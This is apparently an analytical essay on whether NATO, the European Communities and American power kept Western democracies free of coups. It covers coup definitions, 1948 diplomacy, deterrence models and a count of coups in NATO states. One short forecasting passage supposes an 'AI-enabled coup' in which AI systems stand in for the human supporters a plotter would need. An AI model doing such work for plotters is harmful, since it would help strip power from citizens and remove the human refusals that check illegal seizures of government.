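# Whether NATO, EU membership and US hegemony protected democracies from coups

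## What is the claim, and what is the rival explanation?

A coup d'état is an illegal seizure of government by people who already hold positions in the state, most often army officers. Coups were a common way of changing governments in the second half of the twentieth century. In *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, Powell and Thyne (2011) counted 457 attempts in 94 countries, or about seven and a half a year, of which 227 succeeded. Africa had 169 attempts and the Americas 145. The whole of Europe, not only its rich western part, had 12, of which four succeeded. The manuscript *Leadership Transitions and Survival* puts the total of successful coups at 245 by 2024, and Powell, who keeps the data up to date online, added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026.

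Successful coups against elected governments have been very rare in rich Western democracies since 1945. Officers attempted coups in France in 1961 and in Spain in 1981, but both failed. One explanation is that these democracies were protected by NATO, American power, and the prospect and terms of membership in the European Community (later the European Union). The rival explanation is that they would have stayed free of coups even without foreign help, because they were rich, had strong institutions and kept their armies under civilian control.

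### What counts as a coup

Powell and Thyne define a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by the military or other elites inside the state to remove the sitting chief executive. Lawful pressure does not count, so a Thai general who publicly advised his prime minister to resign in 2008 did not attempt a coup. Attempts by rebels, crowds or foreign armies do not count either. Tanzania's army carried out an invasion, not a coup, when it drove out Idi Amin of Uganda in 1979. A coup can still have foreign backing. The 1953 overthrow of Iran's prime minister Mosaddeq counts because Iranians carried it out, even though it probably would not have happened without the CIA. The definition does not require any deaths, and most coups are bloodless.

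Powell and Thyne count a coup attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. They admit that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but it settles awkward cases such as Moscow in 1991, where the plotters removed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days and then lost.

The number of coups counted depends a good deal on such choices. Powell and Thyne began with 2,141 candidate events from 14 earlier lists and rejected about 800 after checking them, mostly because they could find no trace of the event, or because it was only a plot or rumour, or was really rebel fighting. The *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois's Cline Center is broader and lists 1,161 events between 1945 and early 2026: 472 realised coups, 408 attempts and 281 conspiracies.

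Powell and Thyne had good reasons to leave conspiracies out (governments invent plots to justify repression), but the omission matters when studying deterrence. If fear of the foreign reaction makes officers abandon a coup while they are still discussing it, the list has no record of it, and their country looks the same as one where officers never considered a coup.

Democracies can also be lost through self-coups and backsliding. In a self-coup, a leader already in office illegally seizes extra powers. Powell and Thyne removed 52 of these from their list of candidate coups. In backsliding, an elected government gradually weakens elections, courts and other checks on its power, often by steps that are each legal.

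The claim about Western democracies concerns successful coups. Coup attempts are relevant evidence because outside support could work by discouraging them or by making them fail. Self-coups are a borderline case. A foreign ally could punish one much as it would punish a coup, but a coup rate computed from Powell and Thyne's list does not measure them. The claim does not cover democratic backsliding, which even NATO's admirers do not credit it with preventing. Robert Person of the US Military Academy and Michael McFaul, a former American ambassador to Russia, make one of the strongest recent cases for the alliance in *Why NATO Is More Than Democracy's Best Defense* (2024), but they concede that democracy had eroded in Hungary and Turkey while both were members.

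### NATO, the European institutions and American power

Twelve North American and European countries founded NATO in 1949 by signing the North Atlantic Treaty. Under Article 5, each member treats an armed attack on one as an attack on all. In the preamble, the parties say they are determined to protect their peoples' freedom and a shared civilisation that rests on "the principles of democracy, individual liberty and the rule of law". However, democracy was not a condition of entry in 1949, because Portugal, then a dictatorship, was among the founders. The treaty also has no procedure for suspending or expelling a member that stops being a democracy.

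The European Communities began as an economic project in the 1950s, when France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg placed coal and steel under common rules and then set up a common market. The European Union succeeded the Communities in 1993. Its members share a single market and a body of law that national courts must apply, and only democracies can join. Making membership, aid or trade depend on how a country is governed is called conditionality.

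The Council of Europe is separate from the EU. Ten states founded it in 1949 to protect human rights and democracy. Its main instruments are the European Convention on Human Rights and the court in Strasbourg that rules on breaches of it. Its heaviest penalty is to suspend or expel a member, since it has no army and no common market.

The United States backed all three. After 1945 it was the hegemon in Western Europe, meaning a state powerful enough to set the terms on which many others live. It paid for much of the region's recovery through the Marshall Plan, kept troops on the continent and extended its nuclear protection to its allies.

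### How far fear of another Prague shaped the treaty

If NATO's founders had built it to stop coups, that would be some evidence for the outside-support explanation, though not much, since intentions can fail. The event usually cited as evidence of that aim is the Communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948. The Communist leader, Klement Gottwald, was already prime minister of a coalition government and used the crisis to take sole control of the state, so by the definitions above this was closer to a self-coup than to a coup.

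Diplomatic papers show clearly that the Communist takeover of Czechoslovakia alarmed British ministers. On 25 February the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, discussed it with Lewis Douglas, the American ambassador in London. Douglas reported in the telegram *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Douglas) to the Secretary of State* (1948) that Bevin thought their governments were powerless to act, and that he saw possible consequences across western Europe, particularly in Italy, if nobody challenged the seizure. The British Cabinet's *Cabinet conclusions on the Czechoslovak Crisis, dated 3 March 1948* (1948) describe the kind of takeover ministers feared. Communist "Action Committees" had occupied the strategic points of the state "with the connivance of the police and armed forces", and the Social Democrats had made this possible by joining the Communists. The British wanted to keep socialists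 elsewhere, such as Pietro Nenni's in Italy, from doing the same. They also wanted to look strong, so that the Scandinavian countries would not come to terms with Moscow while they still could.

Bevin then proposed an Atlantic pact on 11 March, in a note that the British Embassy (1948) in Washington sent to the State Department. The immediate reason was that Norway's foreign minister had heard from three sources that Moscow might demand a treaty. Bevin cited Czechoslovakia to show how fast the Soviet Union was moving. He hoped that a pact would strengthen the West against "Soviet infiltration" and deter Moscow from using force. He listed Portugal as a possible member without conditions, but Spain only "when it has a democratic regime".

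The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center credits the coup in Prague and the growing tension over Berlin with moving Congress to support a defence pact. In June the Senate passed the Vandenberg Resolution, which endorsed American association with regional defence arrangements, by 64 votes to 6, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

The Communist coup in Prague became less prominent once the treaty talks began. The State Department's *Minutes of the First Meeting of the Washington Exploratory Talks on Security* (1948) record that Robert Lovett, the Under Secretary of State, started from the Vandenberg Resolution and ruled out any kind of American guarantee. They do not mention Czechoslovakia. The State Department's *Index* to its 1948 papers on Western Europe lists some two dozen pages on the coup, but most of them belong to the spring crisis or to the papers on Italy. According to the State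 Department's *Memorandum of the Fourth Meeting of the Working Group* (1948), the American diplomat Charles Bohlen even thought, at the meeting on 20 July, that the allies' draft perhaps overstated Soviet strength.

The agreed paper of 9 September, *Washington Exploratory Conversations on Security* (1948), lists "indirect aggression" among Soviet techniques. Its drafters saw no evidence that Moscow was planning an armed attack, but still made preventing one the first purpose of the arrangement and restoring confidence among Western Europeans the second. The finished treaty has the same emphasis. Article 4 lets a member call for consultation when it believes its political independence is under threat, but Article 5's promise of mutual defence applies only to an armed attack.

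Person and McFaul are right that the 1948 Communist coup in Prague helped convince Western leaders to create NATO. It made ministers move faster and persuaded senators to agree. But these leaders feared a Communist takeover backed by Moscow. Their diplomats were not discussing how to protect members from their own generals, whether or not the alliance later did so. The officers who seized power inside NATO, in Greece in 1967 and Turkey in 1980, were anti-communists.

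### The case for outside support

The best version of the outside-support explanation therefore rests on what the alliance and the Communities did, whatever their founders intended. After the war, Communist parties threatened to take power in France and Italy, and Greece had a civil war. Person and McFaul argue that American protection made a Communist seizure of power less likely. One can add that as fear of a Communist takeover faded, officers lost their favourite pretext for intervening. Person and McFaul also argue that security made prosperity possible, because neither the Marshall Plan nor the EU could have succeeded without it. If they are right, the wealth that the rival explanation appeals to was partly a product of the alliance.

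After the Cold War, the allies could also set conditions for membership. They left Slovakia out of the first eastward enlargement because of its government's antidemocratic practices and poor human-rights record, and admitted it in 2004 after it addressed these problems. Person and McFaul add that membership helped build agreement on civilian control of the armed forces in the new member states.

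In *Democracy from Above* (2005), the political scientist Jon Pevehouse argues more generally that regional organisations can change what the groups best placed to overthrow democracy, above all business elites and the military, lose or gain from it. He supports this with a statistical association and case studies of six countries, including Greece and Turkey. Carles Boix, another political scientist, has used statistical evidence to argue that the survival of democracy depends on which great powers dominate the international system.

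Person and McFaul are less convincing about NATO members that were not always democratic. They acknowledge that Portugal, Greece and Turkey all spent time under authoritarian or military rule while in NATO, but argue that the alliance's collective security made it easier for democracy to emerge there eventually. That may be true, but the argument would fit almost any date on which democracy returned, so it is weak evidence.

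### The domestic case, and how the two fit together

According to Pevehouse, most scholars of democratic transitions have treated domestic politics as the main reason transitions succeed or fail. The factors they study include economic development, economic performance, and institutions such as political parties.

Wealth, established institutions and civilian control of the military could each prevent a coup. Officers in a rich country have comfortable careers to lose, and after a coup they would have to manage an economy that nobody can run by decree. Where parties, courts and the civil service are well established, a junta needs the cooperation of thousands of people who are used to refusing and able to do so. Civilian control works earlier, because few officers will join a plot if elected politicians decide budgets and promotions and officers learn from their first day that politics is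 not their business. This explanation also fits cases that outside protection does not easily account for. Sweden and Switzerland had no coups during the Cold War, although neither belonged to NATO or the European Communities. Greece and Turkey had coups while in NATO, and both were much poorer than most of their allies.

The two explanations are compatible, though. In the chapter *Regional organizations and democratic consolidation* (2009), Pevehouse argues that domestic actors can use regional organisations to secure a new democracy, but says that these organisations do not replace domestic factors. If he is right, outside support may work only where domestic conditions are already fairly good. A junta fears a threat to cut off trade if the country has exporters who would turn against it. Foreign disapproval achieves very little where nobody at home can make use of it. Bevin faced this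 difficulty over Prague, where he feared that a protest with nothing behind it would merely reveal Western weakness. On this combined view, outside support would have had most of its effect in countries between the richest democracies, which hardly needed it, and the least stable countries, which could not use it. Spain, Portugal and Greece in the 1970s were in this middle group.

This makes it hard to tell how much of the credit belongs to NATO. If NATO made its members richer and wealth then prevented coups, comparing equally rich countries will hide part of NATO's effect. A selection effect creates the opposite error, because membership can seem to protect countries that were admitted because they were already stable. Both errors can occur in the same data.

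### Why the answer matters for forecasting

A base rate is how often something has happened in the past. Forecasters often use one as a prior, the probability they start from before looking at the details of a case. Suppose, purely for illustration, that twenty rich democracies went 75 years without a successful coup. That is 1,500 country-years with no events. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way of estimating a rate from few or no events, adds one to the number of events and two to the number of trials. The result is 1 in 1,502, or about 0.07 per cent a year for each country. At that rate, the chance of at least one successful coup among the twenty over the next ten years would be about one in eight.

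That calculation assumes that whatever kept the rate low will continue. Suppose a forecaster sees a 30 per cent chance that outside support was the main cause, a 50 per cent chance that the support will lapse if so, and a coup risk of 1 per cent a year without it. The average risk for the coming year is then 0.15 × 1 per cent plus 0.85 × 0.07 per cent, or about 0.21 per cent. This is three times the historical figure, and most of it comes from the 15 per cent chance that the support was the main cause and lapses. The clean record is weak evidence against that scenario, because the support was in place at the time.

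The same caution applies to domestic causes. Civilian control has depended in part on soldiers, police and officials who could refuse to join a coup. In an AI-enabled coup, AI systems would do work that otherwise requires many human supporters, so a plotter would have fewer people to persuade. The low historical rate of coups is a good guide to that danger only if its causes, foreign or domestic, still prevent coups when plotters need far less help.

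## How can outside powers make a coup less likely, and how can they make it more likely?

Officers who think about a coup weigh what they could win against what they could lose. In its simplest form, their expected gain is

p × (V − S) − (1 − p) × C

where p is the chance that the coup succeeds, V is the value of holding power, S is the cost that outsiders impose on the plotters if they succeed, and C is the cost of failure, such as prison, exile or death. Staying in barracks counts as zero, so the coup is worth trying if the result is positive.

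Suppose, using invented numbers, that power is worth 100 to a group of colonels, that they would lose 60 if a coup failed, and that they have an even chance of success. If no foreign government reacts, their expected gain is 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 60 = 20, and they attempt the coup. If they are certain that their country's allies would punish a successful coup by cutting off trade and aid, reducing the value of power to them by 50, their expected gain is 0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 60 = −5, and they do not attempt a coup. The prospect of sanctions raises the chance of success they need to make an attempt worthwhile from 37.5 per cent to about 55 per cent.

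Plotters bear S only if they win, so it lowers their expected gain by p × S, which is 25 in this example. Suppose the colonels have only a 5 per cent chance of winning, because they live in a rich country where officials, judges and most other officers would refuse their orders. Their expected gain is then −52 before any foreign government reacts, and the same sanctions lower it by only 2.5 more. So the threat of sanctions can hardly explain why the Danish army stayed out of politics. If outsiders deserve much credit for the absence of coups in the richest democracies, it must be for helping to make p so low, for example by making those countries secure enough to grow rich.

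The formula is crude because some plotters act from conviction and give little thought to the consequences, while others badly misjudge their chances. It also treats the plotters as a single person, but a coup depends on whether hundreds of other officers join, resist or wait. Most of those officers want to end up on the winning side, so p depends heavily on what they expect each other to do. This gives foreign governments a second way to intervene. If they announce in the first hours that they will never deal with the plotters, officers who are waiting may stay out. In the example, a fall in p from 50 to 35 per cent would make the coup a losing bet (−4) even without sanctions. This is hard to do in time, though. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* points out that policymakers often have to act before the outcome is clear, and with limited leverage.

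### Plotters have to believe the threat

Sanctions deter a coup only if the plotters expect them. If the colonels think there is a 60 per cent chance that the allies will impose them, the penalty they expect if the coup succeeds falls from 50 to 30, and the coup is again worth attempting, with an expected gain of 5. They would have to be at least 80 per cent sure of the sanctions before they gave up.

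*Cooperation in the Shadow of Future Crisis* (Cottiero 2020) applies this logic to African regional organisations. Neighbouring leaders can lower a coup's expected value by promising to act together against it, as long as the military finds the promise credible. They can refuse to recognise a junta, or send troops to reinstate the deposed leader or get them out safely. Cottiero argues that they do not rescue every leader because these organisations work like insurance clubs, in which members who have contributed troops, money or mediation are the most likely to receive help. In data on 56 African and Middle Eastern states between 1990 and 2015, leaders who both faced a high risk of a coup and had a record of serious human rights abuses contributed soldiers and police to their neighbours more consistently. Leaders in danger therefore seem to think the protection is worth contributing to, but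 this is not evidence that it prevents coups. The protection also extends to unelected incumbents.

A different problem for great powers is that they often need the country they are threatening. In an essay for Tankel's *Policy Roundtable* (2018), a collection on American military aid, the political scientist Andrew Boutton writes that the United States has several times frozen aid to Egypt and Pakistan, then restored it after little change in their behaviour. Such governments know that the United States relies on them to fight terrorists so that it need not send large forces of its own. Boutton also cites research by Walter Ladwig, who found that the United States had more influence over the governments of the Philippines and El Salvador when it enforced the conditions on its aid.

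The Belfer Center's *Why Militaries Support Presidential Coups* makes a similar comparison for self-coups, where officers must decide whether to back a president who is breaking the rules. After Kais Saied's self-coup in Tunisia, the United States cut military aid slowly and only by half, which changed neither his calculations nor the army's. In Brazil in 2022, American pressure reportedly convinced the generals not to help Jair Bolsonaro stay in power. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the two countries differ in many other ways and generals have their own reasons for what they tell reporters. But it does suggest checking whether plotters grow more cautious after seeing outsiders punish a junta and bolder after seeing them back down, as they should if credibility matters.

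### How outside support could prevent coups

If a country has had no coups, that is consistent with every theory of why it had none, so we can only tell the theories apart by looking at what else they predict.

The most obvious way to prevent a coup is to threaten the loss of trade, aid and diplomatic recognition. In a study of how long governments formed by coups last, *Even Generals Need Friends*, Thyne, Powell and colleagues (2018) argue that hostile reactions at home and abroad shorten their time in power. They also find tentative evidence that the reactions of individual states had the strongest effect during the Cold War, and those of international organisations afterwards. These results are hard to interpret because foreign governments may find it easier to condemn a junta that already looks weak. A junta's early fall also deters the next group of officers only if they notice it and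 expect the same treatment.

If this threat worked, we would expect plotters to have discussed the foreign reaction before they acted, and some to have given up because of it. We would expect officers who seized power to have tried to reduce the punishment by promising early elections or keeping a civilian as figurehead. Coups should also have been rarer in countries with more to lose. The European Communities had more leverage than NATO in this respect because they could withhold market access and money.

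Outsiders can also make a coup less attractive by reassuring the people who might otherwise welcome one. Landowners, industrialists and conservative politicians have often turned to the army because they feared what an elected left-wing government would do to them. Pevehouse argues that a common market can calm business elites by limiting what future governments can do. A socialist prime minister bound by European rules on trade and competition cannot easily close the economy, and leaving the common market would be very damaging. Business then has less to gain from a coup, and plotters lose the civilian allies who would have financed and staffed their government.

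Reassurance needs no threat, which helps to distinguish it from fear of sanctions. If it works, we should find that business associations campaigned for membership and spoke against military intervention, and that conservative parties broke off their contacts with officers. The best test is the first election that the left wins after the country has joined or when it is about to join. The army should not intervene then, even though this is when it would once have been most tempted to act.

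A third way to keep officers out of politics is to train them for coalition warfare or peacekeeping. This gives them a profession to be proud of, and the best of them can hope for foreign courses, posts on allied staffs and modern equipment. It also gives the army a main job other than watching its own citizens, which would teach it a great deal about domestic politics. Defence cooperation agreements, which cover routine matters such as training and procurement, might have this effect even though they don't promise mutual defence. The benefits normally reach the army through the lawful government, so officers who overthrow it may lose them. Argentina is a possible example. In the 1990s its government sent soldiers on UN missions and officers abroad to study while the army withdrew from politics. But the army had also lost a war in 1982 and disgraced itself in power, so the missions and foreign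 study may explain little of its withdrawal.

If career ties to allies discourage officers from joining coups, officers with allied postings should be rare among plotters and common among those who refuse to join. Plotters should come mainly from units that have little contact with allies, such as gendarmeries, intelligence services and garrisons in the capital. Evidence that internationally minded officers led a coup would count against this explanation, unless they expected the allies to maintain relations after the coup.

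Foreign troops stationed in a country could make a coup harder to carry out. Plotters cannot be sure that these troops will stay in their bases, and foreign officers who work with the local army every day may hear of a plot. But foreign commanders usually have orders to stay out of local politics, and a state that wants to keep its bases has a reason to get along with whoever controls the country. If garrisons deter coups, we would expect plotters to have sounded out the foreign command or planned around its bases. We would also expect coups to have become rarer when troops arrived and more common when they left. Researchers can use American deployments to test whether coup rates changed in this way, but they must account for how governments choose where to send troops.

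Alliances may also prevent coups by making neighbours less threatening. A government that fears invasion needs a large army and often grants it emergency powers, and generals can say that the country is in too much danger for party politics. An alliance weakens that argument and lets the government spend less on soldiers. But scholars disagree about whether a foreign threat makes coups more or less likely. A serious foreign enemy may keep soldiers at the frontier and persuade civilians and officers to cooperate, and an army without one may start looking for enemies at home. If the reassuring effect of an alliance is stronger, military budgets and emergency powers should shrink after a country joins, and coups should become rarer. The benefit should be smallest where the feared neighbour is a fellow member, as it was for Greece and Turkey.

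### How outside support could cause coups

Foreign weapons and training can strengthen an army against its own government as well as against the enemy. The Egmont Institute's *Security Force Assistance, Social Networks, Coups, and the Re-Ordering of Power Relations* argues that help for the armed forces of fragile states can shift so much power from civilian leaders to soldiers that the soldiers take over. It cites Africa, which had sixteen coup attempts between 2020 and 2024, nine of them successful. According to an essay on Benin in the Journal of Democracy, this can happen gradually. American assistance in the region has focused on elite units and quick results much more than on defence ministries and civilian oversight. The favoured units become more prominent, while the bodies that should supervise, promote and discipline their officers stay weak.

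Training may be riskier than money, because a government can spend money on a loyal guard or on buying off opponents, but it cannot take back what officers have learned. Courses also bring ambitious officers together and build the trust that plotters need most. Amadou Sanogo, the captain who led Mali's coup in 2012, had trained in the United States. Moussa Dadis Camara, who took power in Guinea in 2008, had trained in Germany. Such cases prove little on their own, because foreign powers train tens of thousands of officers and most of them never attempt a coup. The African figures are also weak evidence, because donors send military aid to countries that are fighting insurgents, and a war that is going badly can provoke a coup without any help from donors.

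If foreign military training makes coups more likely, coups should become more frequent after training expands, compared with countries that face similar wars, and trained units should be over-represented among the plotters. Aid that the government can spend as it likes should not have the same effect.

Foreign military courses can give officers a reason to stay loyal, as discussed above, but they can also make a coup more likely. Where civilians decide who goes abroad and who is promoted afterwards, a foreign course is a reward for obeying them. If nobody outside the army has that power, the government gets a more capable army but no more control over it. Training should therefore be harmless or helpful in countries with strong institutions and dangerous in countries without them, so an average across all countries could hide both effects.

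Emergency plans are another danger. An army that prepares for invasion or insurrection draws up lists of people to arrest, assigns units to ministries, radio stations and telephone exchanges, and rehearses doing all of it in a few hours. Plotters need the same preparations and would risk discovery if they made their own. A lawful plan also helps them get other soldiers to move, which is their hardest problem. Junior officers who receive the code word for an emergency have no reason to think they are joining a coup, and by the time they find out, it may have succeeded. The Greek colonels used such a plan in 1967.

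Researchers could connect such a plan to a coup by comparing it with what units did that night and asking soldiers what they thought they were doing. Armies outside alliances also prepare for emergencies, so an ally is responsible only if it asked for the plan, helped design it or paid for the units that carried it out.

A patron may also prefer a loyal junta to an unreliable elected government, in which case S can become a reward. If the colonels in the example expect their ally to welcome them with aid worth 20, their expected gain rises from 20 to 30. Even if the patron promises nothing, plotters can treat S as close to zero if they think it will protest for a week and then do business with them. An alliance may encourage this belief because it is a commitment to a country and not to the particular people who govern it. Rivals inside the state can hope to inherit the bases, the aid and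 the security guarantee if they seize power.

If plotters are counting on the patron to tolerate a coup, we would expect them to sound out its diplomats or intelligence officers beforehand, and to announce in their first broadcast that they will honour the country's alliances. We would also expect them to tend to target governments that had quarrelled with the patron, for example over bases or neutrality. The patron's handling of aid after the coup is the most telling evidence. If it suspended aid briefly and then restored it in full, officers in other allied countries would learn that they had little to fear.

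### Protection that frees rulers to repress

Foreign support for a sitting government can do harm even when the patron sincerely opposes coups. Insecure leaders often turn to coup-proofing, which means organising the state so that the army cannot overthrow them. They dismiss able officers and promote relatives or members of their own ethnic group, build up a separate guard, and push rivals out of the government. The people they exclude may rebel, but a leader who expects a foreign ally to deal with any rebellion has less reason to hold back. Economists use the term moral hazard for taking more risks because someone else will bear part of the consequences.

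Boutton examined this effect in *Coup-Proofing in the Shadow of Intervention* (2019), a study of whether authoritarian rulers treat their armies differently when they can expect an ally to intervene on their behalf. According to Cottiero's summary, leaders are more willing to purge the military when they expect allied support. Because the study covers dictatorships, it has little relevance to Belgium or Norway, where prime ministers did not purge generals for fear of a coup. It is more relevant to NATO members that were not securely democratic.

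Boutton's essay in Tankel's *Policy Roundtable* contains three cases that show how the mechanism might work, and the clearest is South Vietnam in 1966. As the theory predicts, Nguyen Cao Ky removed Nguyen Chanh Thi, a powerful general he feared, immediately after President Lyndon Johnson publicly pledged renewed military support at a summit in Honolulu. Units loyal to Thi mutinied, and a Buddhist uprising almost brought down the government. Ky needed American help to suppress it.

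Iraq is harder to interpret. Boutton argues that the prime minister, Nouri al-Maliki, believed American backing left him free to purge Sunni rivals and choose officers for loyalty. The resulting army later fled from much smaller Islamic State forces in Mosul. Yet Maliki's worst excesses came after American troops left in 2011, and Boutton suggests that their presence had restrained him by making him feel safer. American promises of support may therefore have emboldened him, while the troops' presence restrained him. This is plausible, but the case does little to confirm a theory that can attribute both good and bad behaviour to American support.

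In Niger, President Mahamadou Issoufou purged his senior officers after an attempted coup in 2015 and directed most of the army's resources to his personal guard, while France and the United States invested heavily in the country's stability. Having just survived a coup attempt, Issoufou might have done this without foreign backing. The coup-proofing failed in 2023, when the head of the presidential guard overthrew his elected successor.

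Boutton does not think that military aid always has these effects. He considers it fairly successful in Colombia, Indonesia, South Korea and Jordan, which have stable institutions and had gone decades without a coup attempt. In Indonesia, security cooperation grew much closer in 2005, after reforms had greatly reduced the army's political power. This order suggests that aid did little harm once civilians were in control, but it does not show that aid helped them gain control.

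Purges may raise or lower the risk of a coup. For officers who expect a purge, the value of staying in barracks is no longer zero. If it is −30, even a coup with an expected value of −5 is the better choice. But purges also break up networks and leave the remaining officers afraid to talk to each other, which lowers p. Cottiero warns that coup-proofing can backfire when the army expects it. She also notes in passing that allied protection can give leaders more freedom to balance one armed force against another, which makes soldiers less willing and less able to stage a coup.

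If Boutton's mechanism is at work, purges and arrests should follow soon after new pledges of support, and mutinies or rebellions by those excluded should follow the purges. The number of coups could rise or fall. It might fall because a ruler whom no officer can remove has begun to dismantle the courts and the opposition, and anyone judging only by the number of coups would count that as a success.

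## How many coups happened inside NATO and the EC/EU, and how many in rich democracies outside them?

Six coups have succeeded in NATO countries since 1949: three in Turkey, two in Greece and one in Portugal. Four of them removed elected governments. No coup has succeeded in an EC or EU member, unless the French crisis of May 1958 counts as one, which scholars still disagree about.

The table uses Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup and covers only countries that belonged to NATO at the time. Spain's failed coup of 1981 is missing because Spain didn't join until 1982.

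| Date | Country | Target | Outcome | In the EC/EU? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1958 | France | Elected government | Disputed | Yes |
| May 1960 | Turkey | Elected government | Succeeded | No |
| April 1961 | France | Elected government | Failed | Yes |
| January 1962 | Portugal | Dictatorship | Failed | No |
| February 1962 | Turkey | Elected government | Failed | No |
| May 1963 | Turkey | Elected government | Failed | No |
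| April 1967 | Greece | Civilian government, weeks before an election | Succeeded | No |
| December 1967 | Greece | Dictatorship | Failed | No |
| March 1971 | Turkey | Elected government | Succeeded | No |
| November 1973 | Greece | Dictatorship | Succeeded | No |
| April 1974 | Portugal | Dictatorship | Succeeded | No |
| March 1975 | Portugal | Provisional government | Failed | No |
| November 1975 | Portugal | Provisional government | Failed | No |
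| September 1980 | Turkey | Elected government | Succeeded | No |
| July 2016 | Turkey | Elected government | Failed | No |

The Turkish total matches Quartz's *Coups d'etat have become less common but more successful*, which counts three successes and three failures. Esen's *Civil Military Relations in Turkey* names Talat Aydemir as the leader of the 1962 and 1963 attempts. An appendix to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* (2017) rechecks the coups against dictators in Powell and Thyne's data and confirms the successful coups in Greece in 1973 and Portugal in 1974. A Wikipedia editor, SamuelRiv, copied the Cline Center's events up to 2019 into *List of coups and coup attempts*. That copy seems to include every Turkish, Greek and Portuguese event in the table, but neither French event, and it dates Turkey's 1980 coup two days early. The Cline Center has since added 66 events that Powell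 and Thyne had discarded and 47 from another dataset, so its current list may differ.

*Coups in Europe (1945-Present)*, a list on the hobby site The History Guy, adds Turkey in 1997, when the generals forced out an Islamist prime minister through months of public pressure. If that case counts, the number of successful coups against elected governments inside NATO rises from four to five. The list also adds a 1975 plot in Greece by officers loyal to the fallen junta, whom the government arrested before they acted. Italy, a member of both NATO and the EC, had a similar plot in December 1970, when Prince Junio Valerio Borghese gathered armed men in Rome and then called the operation off during the night. SamuelRiv's copy has no entry for the Italian plot.

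The United States is on the Cline Center's list of coups and attempted coups but not on Powell and Thyne's. The Center's *It Was an Attempted Auto-Coup* (2022) classifies the storming of the Capitol on 6 January 2021 as both an attempted self-coup and an attempted coup by dissidents. The Center's definition covers attacks on any branch of government, and the storming targeted Congress's power to certify the election. The storming does not fit Powell and Thyne's definition because its aim was to keep a chief executive in office.

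### France in 1958 and 1961

Governments in the Fourth Republic, founded in 1946, rarely lasted long. The Center for Systemic Peace's *France* counts twenty-five governments between the liberation of Paris in 1944 and the crisis of 1958, the longest of which lasted sixteen months. By the time of that crisis, France had been fighting Algerian nationalists for more than three years. Many of its officers had lost a war in Indochina and suspected that the politicians would give up Algeria in negotiations too.

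On 13 May 1958, as the National Assembly prepared to vote on Pierre Pflimlin as prime minister, European settlers stormed the government building in Algiers, and the army did not stop them. General Raoul Salan, the French commander in Algeria, took control of the city, set up a Committee of Public Safety and appealed to Charles de Gaulle, the wartime leader, who had been out of office for twelve years. Within days de Gaulle announced that he was ready to take power. On 24 May the revolt spread to Corsica. Officers prepared Operation Resurrection, a plan to land paratroopers near Paris, and ministers were not sure the police or the army in mainland France would resist.

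Pflimlin resigned at the end of the month after about two weeks in office. President René Coty asked de Gaulle to form a government and threatened to resign if the deputies rejected de Gaulle. On 1 June they approved him by 329 votes to 224, and then gave his government power to rule by decree for six months and to draft a new constitution. In September, 79 per cent of voters approved that constitution.

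Whether this was a coup depends on which act one classifies. The mutiny in Algiers was illegal, open and military, but it did not itself remove Pflimlin. A lawful vote in Paris changed the government. Johnson (1983) writes in *De Gaulle and the Founding of the Fifth Republic* that de Gaulle came to power legally and constitutionally, although everyone knew it meant the end of the Fourth Republic. Powell and Thyne discard events that were legal or were not meant to overthrow the chief executive, and a coder could exclude 1958 on either ground. The Center for Systemic Peace's *Coup Data Codebook 2018* (2018) excludes voluntary transfers of power, but whether the 1958 transfer was voluntary is itself disputable. *Cases of Democratic Breakdown* (2021) lists 54 breakdowns between 1950 and 2008 and does not include France.

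Other writers look at the threat behind the vote. The historian Grey Anderson, interviewed in Verso's *The Repressed Origins of the Fifth Republic* (2021), argues that de Gaulle's return to power was a coup. Verfassungsblog's *The Sixtieth Anniversary of the French Constitution* (2018) recalls that François Mitterrand, a future president, attacked de Gaulle's rule in 1964 as a "permanent" coup d'état. Project Syndicate's *From de Gaulle to Putin* calls the change of power a legal coup, because the army's pressure left parliament little choice. In its data on political regimes, the Center for Systemic Peace also treats the crisis as a serious break. It lowers France's democracy score, on a scale from −10 to 10, from 8 to 0 in June 1958, and raises it only to 4 when the Fifth Republic begins in January 1959.

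The Turkish coup of 1971 makes the French case of 1958 harder to dismiss. Turkey's commanders sent a memorandum, the prime minister resigned, and parliament stayed open and approved his successor. Quartz counts this as a successful coup. In France too, a prime minister resigned because soldiers were threatening to remove him, and a parliament under the same threat approved someone else. One difference is that Powell's definition of a successful coup requires power to go to the perpetrators or their agents, and de Gaulle was not the officers' agent. But the army did remove an elected government by threatening force, so it seems safest to calculate the rates both with and without 1958.

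NATO and the EC did not prevent the crisis. NATO had its headquarters in Paris, American troops were stationed in France, and the North Atlantic Treaty explicitly covered the Algerian departments where the mutiny began. The EC was five months old and had no penalties for such a case. Perhaps fear of isolation abroad made the officers prefer de Gaulle and a parliamentary vote to a junta. But domestic reasons are enough to explain that choice, since only de Gaulle was acceptable to both the army and most deputies.

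De Gaulle then moved towards Algerian independence, and in January 1961 French voters backed self-determination for Algeria in a referendum. On the night of 21 April four retired generals, Maurice Challe, Edmond Jouhaud, André Zeller and Salan, seized Algiers with a Foreign Legion parachute regiment. Parisians expected paratroopers to land. De Gaulle appeared on television in uniform, forbade anyone to obey the generals and assumed emergency powers. Conscripts in Algeria heard him on their transistor radios, and many refused to follow officers who had joined the putsch. Pilots flew transport aircraft back to France so the plotters could not use them. In France, millions of workers joined a one-hour strike held by the unions. The putsch collapsed after four days.

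De Gaulle and the French left each claimed to have defeated the 1961 Algiers putsch, according to a civilresistance.info summary of John Talbott's history of the Algerian War. Both claims credit people inside France. President Kennedy sent de Gaulle a message of support, but it probably influenced few conscripts in the Algerian desert. The career of General Maurice Challe, one of the putsch's leaders, also weakens the idea that allied postings keep officers loyal, because he had commanded NATO's forces in Central Europe a few months earlier.

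France was in NATO and the EC during both crises, so membership cannot explain why the army got its way in 1958 and failed in 1961. In 1958 few people were willing to fight for the Fourth Republic. In 1961 the president had just won a referendum on the policy the generals wanted to reverse, and the conscripts wanted to go home.

### Rates per member-year

The number of coups should be compared with the number of years in which one could have happened. If each calendar year in which a country was a member, even for part of the year, counts as one member-year, NATO had 1,476 member-years by the end of 2025. The EC/EU had 1,051, starting with the European Economic Community in 1958. NATO members had six successful coups, a rate of about 0.41 per cent a year.

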